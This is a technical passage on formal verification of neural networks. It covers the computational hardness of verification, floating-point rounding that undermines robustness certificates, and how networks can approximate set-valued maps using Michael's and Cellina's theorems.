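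Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even if we already have a robust one. I would qualify this, because the hardness comes from boxes where we do not already know how the original network behaves. If we know that a network is robust on the boxes around a finite list of inputs, we can run it once on each input and build a new network that returns the recorded class on each box, using indicators like those in the existence proof. The new network's size is proportional to the number of listed inputs times the number of coordinates. It would be useless on new inputs, but it meets the definition of provable robustness on the list.

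### Verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues had already linked verification to 3SAT in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, they asked whether some input meets the input conditions and produces an output that meets the output conditions. If the output conditions describe a failure, the question is whether the network can fail. They claimed that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange, in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

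Katz and colleagues argued that the question is in NP because one can guess a failing input and run the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a failing input with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each activation uses. With the pieces fixed, checking for a failing input is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Standard results about linear programs also limit the number of digits such an input needs. The proof works for any activation made of finitely many linear pieces.

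The problem in the hardness half was that it used real numbers as truth values. Suppose every negative number stands for "false". Then −3 and −1 both mean "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1, which still means "false", and 1, which doesn't. Katz and colleagues used a more careful encoding than this, but it had similar problems, which they fixed in a later version of their paper.

The problem remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the first version of the work by Sälzer and Lange, proves NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer. The 2022 version shows that a single output is enough for NP-hardness. The problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value.

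Limiting the number of ReLUs does help. Sälzer and Lange show that if this number stays below a fixed bound, trying every sign combination takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

A verification query can require an exact output, and this can force an input to be exactly 0 or 1. For example, we can require

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12$$

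The result on range approximation shows that the problem remains hard even without perfect precision, because the two kinds of formula give maximum outputs that are far apart.

Deciding whether a failure exists is NP-complete, while deciding that there is none is coNP-complete. If a verifier reports a counterexample, we can confirm it by running the network on it once. But if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, no proof system has short proofs for all true safety claims.

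### Networks that run in a loop

So far, each network has run once. In a loop, the output becomes the next input, so the state after $k$ steps is

$$x_k = N(N(\cdots N(x_0) \cdots))$$

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that such loops are Turing complete even if $N$ is a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The loops can therefore simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

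The construction stores an endless tape of bits in a single number. Ordinary binary notation would not work, because $0.0111\ldots$ and $0.1$ are the same number, and a continuous function cannot read the first bit near $\tfrac12$. Bournez and colleagues use base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become

$$\frac34 + \frac1{16} + \frac3{64} = \frac{55}{64}$$

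A tape that starts with 0 gives a number between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$, and a tape that starts with 1 gives a number between $\tfrac56$ and 1. Because there is a gap between these intervals, a continuous ramp can read the first bit. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read.

The first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position. The second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is working space.

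The fourth coordinate records whether the network has read an invalid digit. We need it when we verify a whole box of starting points, because almost all points in a box contain digits other than 1 and 3 and so do not represent a tape. No continuous function can correct them all, since any continuous map from a box to the set of valid tapes is constant. The network therefore checks each digit before using it. The fourth coordinate starts at 0, becomes positive at the first invalid digit and never decreases. If the target region requires this coordinate to be 0, invalid starting points cannot produce a false success.

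The difficulty of deciding whether a loop can reach a given region depends on the limit on its number of steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Deciding whether the loop can reach a region | Approximating its worst-case output within an error below 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written as a row of $T$ marks | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Written as a binary number | NEXP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| No limit | Undecidable | Undecidable |

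The description of the problem is at least as long as the number of steps in the first row, but it can be much shorter in the second, since 30 binary digits are enough to specify a billion steps. NEXP is like NP but allows proofs of exponential length. It is provably larger than NP, so the problem in the second row has no polynomial-time algorithm even if $P = NP$.

In the third row, no algorithm gives a correct answer for every loop. If a loop can reach a failure, a search through starting points and step counts will eventually find it. But for some loops that never fail, any sound verifier must run forever or give up. This holds even for a single starting point, because predicting whether one run ever reaches a failure can require solving the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

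The result in the first row also applies to a single pass through a deep, narrow network, since we can write out the steps as layers. Verification is therefore NP-complete for feed-forward networks of width 4. Bournez and colleagues report that verification is easy for width 1 and that its difficulty for width 2 is an open question.

### Allowing small errors

Verification might be easier if the verifier could give either answer in borderline cases. In this tolerant version, it must answer "yes" if some input produces an output within $\delta$ of the failure region, and "no" if every output is more than $2\delta$ away. Either answer is acceptable if the closest output is between these distances. Researchers have another reason to study this version for smooth activations such as tanh, because whether exact verification is even decidable for them depends on unproved conjectures.

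Bournez and colleagues prove that the tolerant version is still NP-complete at width 6, both for a single pass and for loops in the first row of the table. Their result covers ReLU and most common smooth activations. Four neurons per layer carry the four coordinates, and two more approximate a ReLU as accurately as necessary. The approximation errors do not change the answer because failing and safe cases are far apart. If the step limit is written in binary, the errors could grow over exponentially many steps, and the difficulty of the tolerant version is still unknown.

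The table shows that for ReLU loops with no step limit, even a rough estimate of the worst-case output is undecidable. This result allows error in the answer but assumes the loop itself runs in exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an initial error of $\epsilon$ can grow to $4^k \epsilon$ after $k$ moves. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, or about 26 base-4 digits, so they cannot hold a long tape. A loop in double precision also has only finitely many states, so deciding what it can reach is possible in principle, but four 64-bit numbers allow up to $2^{256}$ states.

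Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that loops whose steps never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, because such loops cannot keep magnifying less and less significant digits.

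## Do the guarantees survive floating-point arithmetic?

Almost all the proofs so far assume exact real arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every operation, so a property proved for the exact network may not hold for the one that runs. The existence theorem for interval bounds is nevertheless stronger in floating-point arithmetic, where some network has bounds with no error. But guarantees for trained networks can fail, because these networks often run on hardware whose rounding the verifier does not model.

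### Arithmetic with four significant bits

A floating-point number, or float, consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits (the significand) and a power of two. The usual format for neural networks, float32, has a 24-bit significand, while float64 has 53 bits and float16 has 11. Every format contains finitely many numbers, and the largest in float16 is 65,504. After each operation the computer rounds the exact result to the nearest float. If two floats are equally near, it takes the one whose last bit is 0.

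We can follow the rounding by hand in a small format with a 4-bit significand. Between 8 and 16 this format contains only whole numbers, and between 16 and 32 only even ones. The sum $16 + 1$ is halfway between 16 and 18 and rounds to 16, so

$$(16 + 1) - 16 = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (16 - 16) + 1 = 1$$

The order in which numbers are added therefore affects the result. The same happens in float32 with $2^{24}$ in place of 16. A neuron can add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the network processes at once.

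Rounding also breaks the proofs of the real-valued interval theorem. For example, the network that Baader and colleagues use for $\min(x, y)$ subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$, among other terms. For $x = 16$ and $y = 0.5$ in the 4-bit format, $x + y$ and $x - y$ both round to 16, so these terms cancel and the network returns 0 instead of 0.5. The proof for squashable activations fails differently, because it multiplies by a number that grows as the permitted error shrinks and can exceed the largest float.

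### A theorem with no error term

Hwang, Lee, Park, Park and Saad found a new proof, which they present in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. Let $f$ be any function from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}$, continuous or not, and let $\hat f$ be the function that rounds the value of $f$ to the nearest float. Then there is a floating-point network $\nu$ such that, for every box $B$ of floats in $[-1, 1]^d$,

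$$\nu^{\#}(B) = [\,\min \hat f(B),\; \max \hat f(B)\,]$$

A single network works for all boxes. If $B$ is a single point, the theorem implies that $\nu$ equals $\hat f$ there. The interval analysis in this theorem rounds to the nearest float and adds in the same order as the network, so its bounds describe the floating-point network rather than an idealised one.

The number format must have $E \ge 5$ exponent bits and an $(M + 1)$-bit significand, with $3 \le M \le 2^{E-1}$. Float16, float32, float64 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, all meet these conditions. For ReLU, the result also holds in two 8-bit formats that do not meet all of them.

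Leaving out some limits on the sizes of the constants, the activation $\sigma$ must satisfy three conditions:

- It returns exactly 0 at one input and a moderate nonzero value at another, and between these inputs it stays between the two values.
- There are two neighbouring floats $\eta < \eta^+$ such that $\sigma(x) \le \sigma(\eta) < \sigma(\eta^+) \le \sigma(y)$ whenever $x \le \eta$ and $y \ge \eta^+$, or the same with all inequalities between values of $\sigma$ reversed.
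- It does not change too steeply on either side of these two floats.

ReLU, GELU, ELU, softplus, sigmoid and tanh all qualify if the software rounds them correctly, meaning it always returns the float nearest to the exact value.

### Rounding as an activation function

Even the identity function, $\sigma(x) = x$, satisfies the conditions. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation is only an affine function, but in floating-point arithmetic, rounding itself can do the work of an activation. Consider the network that adds 16 in one layer and subtracts it in the next:

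$$\nu(x) = (x + 16) - 16$$

| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After adding 16 and rounding | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Output in the 4-bit format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output in exact arithmetic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

For inputs from 0 to 2.75, the network computes a step function, and interval analysis bounds it exactly. On $[0.5, 1]$, both endpoints round to 16 after the addition, so the result is $[0, 0]$. The result is $[2, 2]$ on $[1.125, 2.75]$ and $[0, 2]$ on $[0.5, 1.5]$. If we add and subtract 8 instead, the step moves to 0.5 and the network returns exactly 0 or 1 for every input in $[0, 1]$.

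### Building any function from steps

The general construction starts from steps like this one and has four stages.

1. For each float $z$, one subnetwork returns a constant $K$ when $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for $x \ge z$. An affine layer moves the inputs on the two sides of $z$ to the two sides of $\eta$. Further layers then use rounding to merge everything on each side into a single number.
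2. Adding the subnetworks for all the sides of a box and applying another step gives an indicator of the box, which returns $K$ inside the box and 0 outside it. With very many inputs, the network has to add in groups, because a running count eventually stops growing. In float16, for example, $2048 + 1$ rounds to 2048.
3. For any set $S$ of inputs, the network adds the indicators of all boxes inside $S$ and applies a step to the sum. The bounds are then exactly $[K, K]$ on every box inside $S$.
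4. Suppose $\hat f$ is never negative, and let $0 = z_0 < z_1 < z_2 < \dots$ be the nonnegative floats in order. The network adds the indicators of the sets where $\hat f \ge z_i$, each multiplied by a weight that makes its contribution close to $z_i - z_{i-1}$. With suitable weights, rounding makes the sum of the first $k$ contributions exactly $z_k$.

The last stage slices the function by height, as the real-valued proof does. That proof loses precision on partly full slices, which don't occur here because $\hat f$ takes no values between neighbouring floats.

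The depth barely depends on the number of inputs. If the subnetworks for the single steps have depths $L_\phi$ and $L_\psi$, the indicator of a box has depth

$$L_\phi + (L_\psi - 1)\big(\lceil \log_{2^M} d \rceil + 1\big)$$

In float32 this is the same for any number of inputs from 2 to about 8 million. But the width grows rapidly with the number of inputs, because Stage 3 uses an indicator for every box inside the set. Float16 has 30,721 numbers from −1 to 1, which gives about 472 million possible intervals for a single input, $2 \times 10^{17}$ boxes for two inputs and $10^{6800}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The construction is therefore even less practical than the real-valued one.

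### Comparison with the real-valued theorem

| | Real numbers | Floats |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any continuous function on a compact set | Any function on $[-1, 1]^d$, rounded |
| Error of the bounds | Any $\delta > 0$ | None |
| Activations | Squashable ones | Most common ones, and the identity |
| Number of boxes | Infinite | Finite |

Exact bounds are possible in floating-point arithmetic because there are only finitely many boxes. The impossibility proof for $1 - |x|$ over the real numbers needs boxes whose radii come arbitrarily close to 1. In float32, the largest number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so a radius below 1 can get no closer than that.

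Some activations work only over the real numbers. Suppose an activation is constant on all finite floats and rises only beyond them. It is squashable, so the real-valued theorem applies, but a floating-point network can never use the rise.

The floating-point theorem also gives a simpler result about robust classifiers. Suppose that a floating-point classifier, which need not be a neural network, is locally robust at every input in some set. Then there is a network that predicts the same classes on that set, and interval analysis can prove that this network is robust there. The proof uses targets that give the winning class a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0. The winning class does not change within the box around each input in the set, so the bounds there are exactly $[1, 1]$ and $[0, 0]$. The real-valued version needed a positive margin and had to avoid jumps at decision boundaries.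 The floating-point version has neither requirement because its target may jump.

Hwang and colleagues prove a further corollary about programs that always terminate, accept finite floats and return finite or infinite ones. For any such program, there is another that computes the same function using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants, with no branches or loops. The new program's interval bounds are also exact. In exact arithmetic, programs with these restrictions could compute only polynomials. The result doesn't extend to infinite inputs, because neither addition nor multiplication ever turns infinity into a finite number.

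### A different machine, a different function

These networks rely on one particular way of rounding. In float64, $(x + 16) - 16$ returns 0.5 for an input of 0.5. If the software rearranges the expression to $x + (16 - 16)$, the step disappears in every format. The theorem assumes that sums run from left to right and that activations are correctly rounded. Graphics processors often add in other orders, and implementations of functions such as tanh can be off by several units in the last place.

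*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions for outputs at single inputs. It shows that networks can represent every function between floats exactly, for any fixed order of summation and for many activations with small errors. The first layer must be able to distinguish every pair of different inputs. Implementations of sine, tanh and ReLU meet this condition, but correctly rounded cosine does not in various formats. The result does not cover interval bounds, and a network built for one summation order may still compute a different function under another.

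The same difficulty arises when verifying trained networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness, neither of which implies the other. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the exact network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, including different outputs from repeated runs on the same input.

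### False certificates

Verifiers that ignore rounding in the deployed network have certified false claims. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated the robustness claims of a complete verifier. Szász and colleagues later built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic operations, and none of the well-known verifiers they tested was practically sound.

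More accurate arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve this problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a certifier that proves local robustness from a Lipschitz bound, computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier makes no rounding errors, but the network still makes them when it runs in floating point. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers in float32, at values of $\varepsilon$ between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

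Such changes are far too small to matter. At the values of $\varepsilon$ researchers normally use, the search found no false certificates for these networks. Networks whose weights had been chosen to amplify rounding errors did receive false certificates. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding therefore seems to pose little danger for an honestly trained float32 network of this kind, but much more for a network from an untrusted source.

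This gap can affect most of the verifiers described earlier. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for rounding inside a verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The intervals become slightly wider, but they always contain the exact result. In the 4-bit format, outward rounding gives $[16, 18]$ for $16 + 1$, and subtracting 16 leaves $[0, 2]$, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

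Outward rounding is sound for the deployed network only if the verifier adds in a suitable order. Suppose the verifier computes $(16 - 16) + 1$. No rounding occurs, so its interval is $[1, 1]$. A machine that computes $(16 + 1) - 16$ and rounds 17 to 16 returns 0, which is outside that interval. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding is sound if the verifier follows the deployed network's fixed order and precision. If the machine may use any order, the verifier may choose one that misses a possible output. Zonotopes and linear bounds have the same problem, and sorting the numbers by size does not always fix it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard.

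One solution is to make the deployed network predictable by fixing the order of every operation in software. According to *TAO* (2025), this takes engineering work and slows the network down.

A verifier can also analyse the network's program code, in which the number format and the order of operations are explicit. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%, so this approach is not ready for use. The simplest interval rule evaluates an increasing activation only at the two ends of the interval. One of their examples shows that this is unsafe unless the implementation also never decreases. The softsign function, $x/(1 + |x|)$, is increasing, but a float32 implementation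 returns 0.9375 for 15 and 0.93749994 for 15.0000029.

### Bounding the error for every order

Murray takes a different approach, which does not require the order of summation. When a neuron adds $n$ products, standard error analysis says that the relative rounding error, measured against the sum of the products' absolute values, is at most

$$(1 + u)^n - 1$$

whatever the order, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for float32 and $2^{-11}$ for float16. For 784 inputs, the bound is about 0.005% in float32 but 47% in float16.

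From bounds like this, Murray computes how far rounding can move the margin between two classes. A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, since rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore passes through the exact network. Let $\hat m$ be the margin of the floating-point network, $m$ that of the exact network, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $m$. Let $E_0$ bound the rounding error at the test input $x$, and let $E_\varepsilon$ bound it at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For any such input $x'$,

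$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_0 - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon$$

If the last expression is positive for every rival class, the deployed network's predicted class cannot change. The method must also check that no intermediate result overflows.

The extra terms make some true claims unprovable. Murray can recover part of the loss by also running the network on the test input in float64 and measuring how far the float32 run deviates. The table gives certified accuracy for the Lipschitz method and for DeepPoly, one of the linear-bound methods. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, which researchers divide into classes in two ways.

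| Test set | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
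| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The float32 figures overstate DeepPoly's performance, because Murray's comparison counts only part of the rounding error and uses a smaller region around each input. DeepPoly adds a rounding term for every product in its analysis, and these terms build up through the network. The Lipschitz method was also faster, at 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 for DeepPoly on a graphics processor.

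The loss is largest for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large relative to $\varepsilon$. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, while the margin required by the exact check grows with $\varepsilon$. The norm is about 200 times $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. In float64 the rounding terms cause no loss for either method, and in float16 neither method could certify any image.

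These guarantees cover standard floating-point operations in a stated format, but not yet hardware that fuses several operations into one or mixes formats within a sum.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Apart from rounding, another reason to distrust the leading verifiers is that they are large programs, and several have given wrong answers in competitions. Proving such a program correct is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can produce a proof, which a much smaller program called a proof checker then checks.

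For a bound from the triangle relaxation, the verifier only has to record which inequalities to add and their weights, and the checker does the addition. If the verifier splits the problem into branches, the proof must include such a list for each branch and evidence that the branches cover the whole region.

The proofs can therefore become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary parts, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the property for a smaller network and adds a proof that the smaller network over-approximates the original. Any verifier can search for a suitable smaller network, and the tool attempts a proof only after the search succeeds.

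The proof checker has to be reliable too. Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Researchers have since built a certified checker. But even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it receives. If that statement describes the network in exact arithmetic, the proof applies to the deployed network only when combined with a bound on rounding error.

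## What changes when the function to be approximated returns a set?

So far, the network had many outputs only because it had many inputs. Some functions return a whole set at a single input. Suppose a vehicle at position $x$ moves to $0.9x + d$, where $d$ is an unknown gust between −0.1 and 0.1. Its possible next positions are

$$F(x) = [\,0.9x - 0.1,\; 0.9x + 0.1\,]$$

Mathematicians call $F$ a set-valued map. Neural controllers with imperfect sensors produce such maps too. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes, for each state $x$, a box containing all the commands a controller could issue there.

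A network returns one value per input, so the universal approximation theorem does not apply directly to a set-valued function $F$. We can look for a network that picks one value from each set, or for a way to represent the whole set. One value is enough if $F(x)$ is the set of acceptable steering commands, but if $F(x)$ is the set of possible effects of a gust, a safety claim has to cover all of them.

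### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

A small change in the input can make the returned set suddenly gain or lose points, so continuity splits into two conditions.

- $F$ is upper hemicontinuous at $x$ if, whenever $F(x) \subseteq O$, also $F(x') \subseteq O$ for all $x'$ close enough to $x$. Nearby sets then have no points far from $F(x)$.
- $F$ is lower hemicontinuous at $x$ if, whenever $F(x)$ meets $O$, so does $F(x')$ for all $x'$ close enough to $x$. Every point of $F(x)$ then has points of the nearby sets close to it.

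Many authors write "semicontinuous" instead. If the sets are compact, both conditions hold together exactly when the Hausdorff distance between $F(x')$ and $F(x)$ goes to 0 as $x'$ approaches $x$. We then call $F$ continuous.

The sign map satisfies only the upper condition at 0:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \{-1\} & x < 0 \\ [-1, 1] & x = 0 \\ \{1\} & x > 0 \end{cases}$$

For the sign map, the sets $F(x)$ at inputs near 0 all lie inside $F(0)$, but none of them contains a point close to 0.5, which is in $F(0)$. The map describes an idealised relay. *Distance-Residual Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies systems whose velocity belongs to a set $F(t, x)$, and assumes that $F$ is upper hemicontinuous with compact, convex values. The sign map meets these conditions.

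No continuous function picks a value from each of these sets, because it would have to jump from −1 to 1 at 0. A continuous function $f$ also can't stay close to the sets at every input. The value $f(0)$ is at least 1 away from at least one of −1 and 1, so $f$ has an error of almost 1 or more at some input near 0.

The graphs can still be close. The network

$$N_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(kx + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(kx - 1) - 1$$

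rises from −1 to 1 between $-1/k$ and $1/k$. Its steep part runs alongside the vertical segment in the graph of $F$, and the Hausdorff distance between the two graphs is at most $1/k$. For $k = 100$ this is 0.01, although at $x = 0.001$ the network returns 0.1 and the only correct value is 1.

### Michael's theorem

A selection of $F$ is a function $f$ with $f(x) \in F(x)$ for every $x$. *Continuous Selections of Multivalued Mappings* (Repovš and Semenov, 2014) states Michael's 1956 theorem that $F$ has a continuous selection if it is lower hemicontinuous with nonempty, closed, convex values. The domain can be any paracompact space, such as any subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$, and the values can lie in any Banach space, such as $\mathbb{R}^m$.

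The main step of the proof looks much like a network.

1. Pick a point $y_i$ in $F(x_i)$ for many inputs $x_i$. By lower hemicontinuity, $y_i$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $F(x)$ for all $x$ in some neighbourhood of $x_i$.
2. Blend these points, using weights that add up to 1 and vanish outside the neighbourhoods, like the hats of the classical construction.
3. At each $x$, every point with a positive weight is within $\varepsilon$ of $F(x)$. Since $F(x)$ is convex, so is the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the blend stays in that set.

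Repeating this with smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$ gives an exact selection in the limit. We need the values to be closed only for this last step, because the limit could otherwise be a boundary point that the value doesn't contain. According to Repovš and Semenov, we can drop this assumption when the values are finite-dimensional and the domain is a metric space, as they are for networks.

On a compact domain, the classical theorem then gives a network within $\delta$ of the selection, and so within $\delta$ of $F(x)$ at every input. If $F$ is continuous with compact values and every $F(x)$ contains a ball of radius greater than $\delta$, we can trim a margin of $\delta$ from each set before applying Michael's theorem, and the network's output then lies in $F(x)$ itself. But the network still returns only one value, from which we cannot infer what else $F(x)$ contains.

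A continuous set-valued map may have no continuous selection if its values are not convex. Let $x$ be the point at angle $\theta$ on a circle, and let $F(x)$ contain the two unit vectors at angles $\theta/2$ and $\theta/2 + 180^\circ$. This map is continuous, but one full turn of $x$ carries each vector onto the other, so a continuous function that follows one vector returns to its starting point with the wrong value. Adding the segment between the vectors makes the sets convex, and the constant 0 is then a selection, but it is far from both original values. Similarly, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a network trained by squared error on equal numbers of both manoeuvres learns to average them and drive straight ahead.

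### Cellina's theorem

The sign map does not satisfy Michael's conditions, but Cellina's 1969 approximate selection theorem covers it. Repovš and Semenov (2002) state the theorem in *On Strong Approximations of USC Nonconvex-Valued Mappings*. Let $F$ be an upper hemicontinuous map from a metric space to a normed space, with nonempty convex values. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a continuous $f$ whose graph lies within $\varepsilon$ of the graph of $F$, meaning that each $f(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a value that $F$ takes at some input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

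On a compact domain, a network within $\delta$ of $f$ has its graph within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the graph of $F$. This doesn't mean that the network's graph covers the graph of $F$. Later theorems by Cellina and Beer provide that as well, if the values are compact and the domain has no isolated points. (At an isolated point, one value cannot stand for a whole set.)

The stronger result lets us recover the sets from an ordinary function. Suppose the graphs of $f$ and $F$ are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in both directions, and let $B$ be the box of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. Every value in $F(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(B)$, and every value in $f(B)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a value that $F$ takes within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$. We can therefore use the output set of an ordinary network on a small box in place of $F(x)$. For the sign map, $N_k$ maps $[-1/k, 1/k]$ exactly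 onto $[-1, 1]$.

The approximating function $f$ has to be very steep. If $F(x) = [-1, 1]$ for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, then $f$ has to go from nearly −1 to nearly 1 inside every interval of width $2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes a slope of at least 99.

Repovš and Semenov weaken the convexity condition in their 2002 paper. They require every weighted average of points of $F(x)$ lying in a ball of radius $r$ to be within $qr$ of $F(x)$, where $q < 1$ is the same for all balls and all $x$. This allows $F(x)$ to have a shallow dent but not to consist of two separate points, because their midpoint is almost $r$ away from both when the ball only just contains them. This agrees with the example on the circle, which has no approximate selection either.

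### An extra input

To represent the whole set, we can give the network a second input $z$ and let it range over a fixed compact set $U$. Suppose

$$F(x) = \{\, f(x, z) : z \in U \,\}$$

for a continuous function $f$. In the vehicle example, $z$ is the gust. Universal approximation on the compact set $K \times U$ gives a network with $|N(x, z) - f(x, z)| \le \delta$ everywhere. Since pointwise closeness carries over to output sets, the set $\{N(x, z) : z \in U\}$ is within Hausdorff distance $\delta$ of $F(x)$ for every $x$ in $K$.

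This reduces the set-valued problem to the ordinary one, because the values that the learned map takes on an input region $S$ together form the output set $N(S \times U)$, which any verifier can bound. To prove something about $F$ itself, we also need to know $\delta$ and widen that bound by it.

A set-valued map $F$ has a continuous parametrisation if it is continuous on a compact domain and its values are nonempty compact convex subsets of $\mathbb{R}^m$. To construct one, let $U$ be a box containing every $F(x)$, and for $z \in U$ let $f(x, z)$ be the point of $F(x)$ nearest to $z$. This point is unique because $F(x)$ is convex, and it varies continuously with both $x$ and $z$. Every point of $F(x)$ is its own nearest point, so $f(x, z)$ takes every value in $F(x)$ as $z$ ranges over $U$.

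Neither the sign map nor the map on the circle has a continuous parametrisation, because fixing $z$ would give a continuous selection, which neither map has.

*Bifurcation Models* (2026) proves a theorem about neural networks for functions whose values are finite sets, $\{f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x)\}$, where each branch $f_i$ is locally Lipschitz and branches may merge. The set could contain the solutions of an equation, for example. This proof also sends a point $y$ to the nearest member of the set, but because the set need not be convex, the nearest member can change abruptly where two are equally near. The theorem does not cover the map on the circle, because that map's two values cannot be separated into continuous branches.

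### Support functions

A compact convex set is also determined by how far it extends in each direction. Its support function gives this distance for every unit vector $p$:

$$h(x, p) = \max_{y \in F(x)} p \cdot y, \qquad F(x) = \{\, y : p \cdot y \le h(x, p) \text{ for all } p \,\}$$

For intervals there are only two directions, so a network with one output for each endpoint is enough. In general, the network takes $x$ and $p$ as inputs. If $F$ is continuous, so is $h$, and the classical theorem applies again.

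Suppose a network $h_N$ is within $\delta$ of $h$ everywhere. Then the set of all $y$ with $p \cdot y \le h_N(x, p) + \delta$ for every $p$ contains $F(x)$, and none of its points is more than $2\delta$ from $F(x)$, so a safety proof can use this set. If $F(x)$ is not convex, the same formula gives its convex hull, which for the robot would include driving into the obstacle.

An arbitrary network may not be the support function of any set. *Parametrizing Convex Sets Using Sublinear Neural Networks* (2026) uses an architecture that always produces a support function, and proves that the resulting sets can approximate any convex set arbitrarily closely in Hausdorff distance. The proof first approximates the set by a polytope, whose support function is the maximum of $p_i \cdot p$ over its corners $p_i$. The network then approximates that maximum smoothly. The theorem applies to a single fixed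 set and does not cover sets that vary with $x$.

### Where a learned function is small

Sets that are not convex need a different representation. We can learn a function $g(x, y)$ that measures how far the pair $(x, y)$ is from the graph of $F$. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations, and takes the values $y$ that minimise the learned function. Let $g$ be twice the distance to the graph, and let the network $g_N$ be within $\varepsilon$ of $g$. Every pair the method returns is within $\varepsilon$ of the true graph, but the method can miss true values. For example, if $F(x) = \{-1, 1\}$ and $g_N$ is slightly lower at 1 than at −1, it returns only 1.

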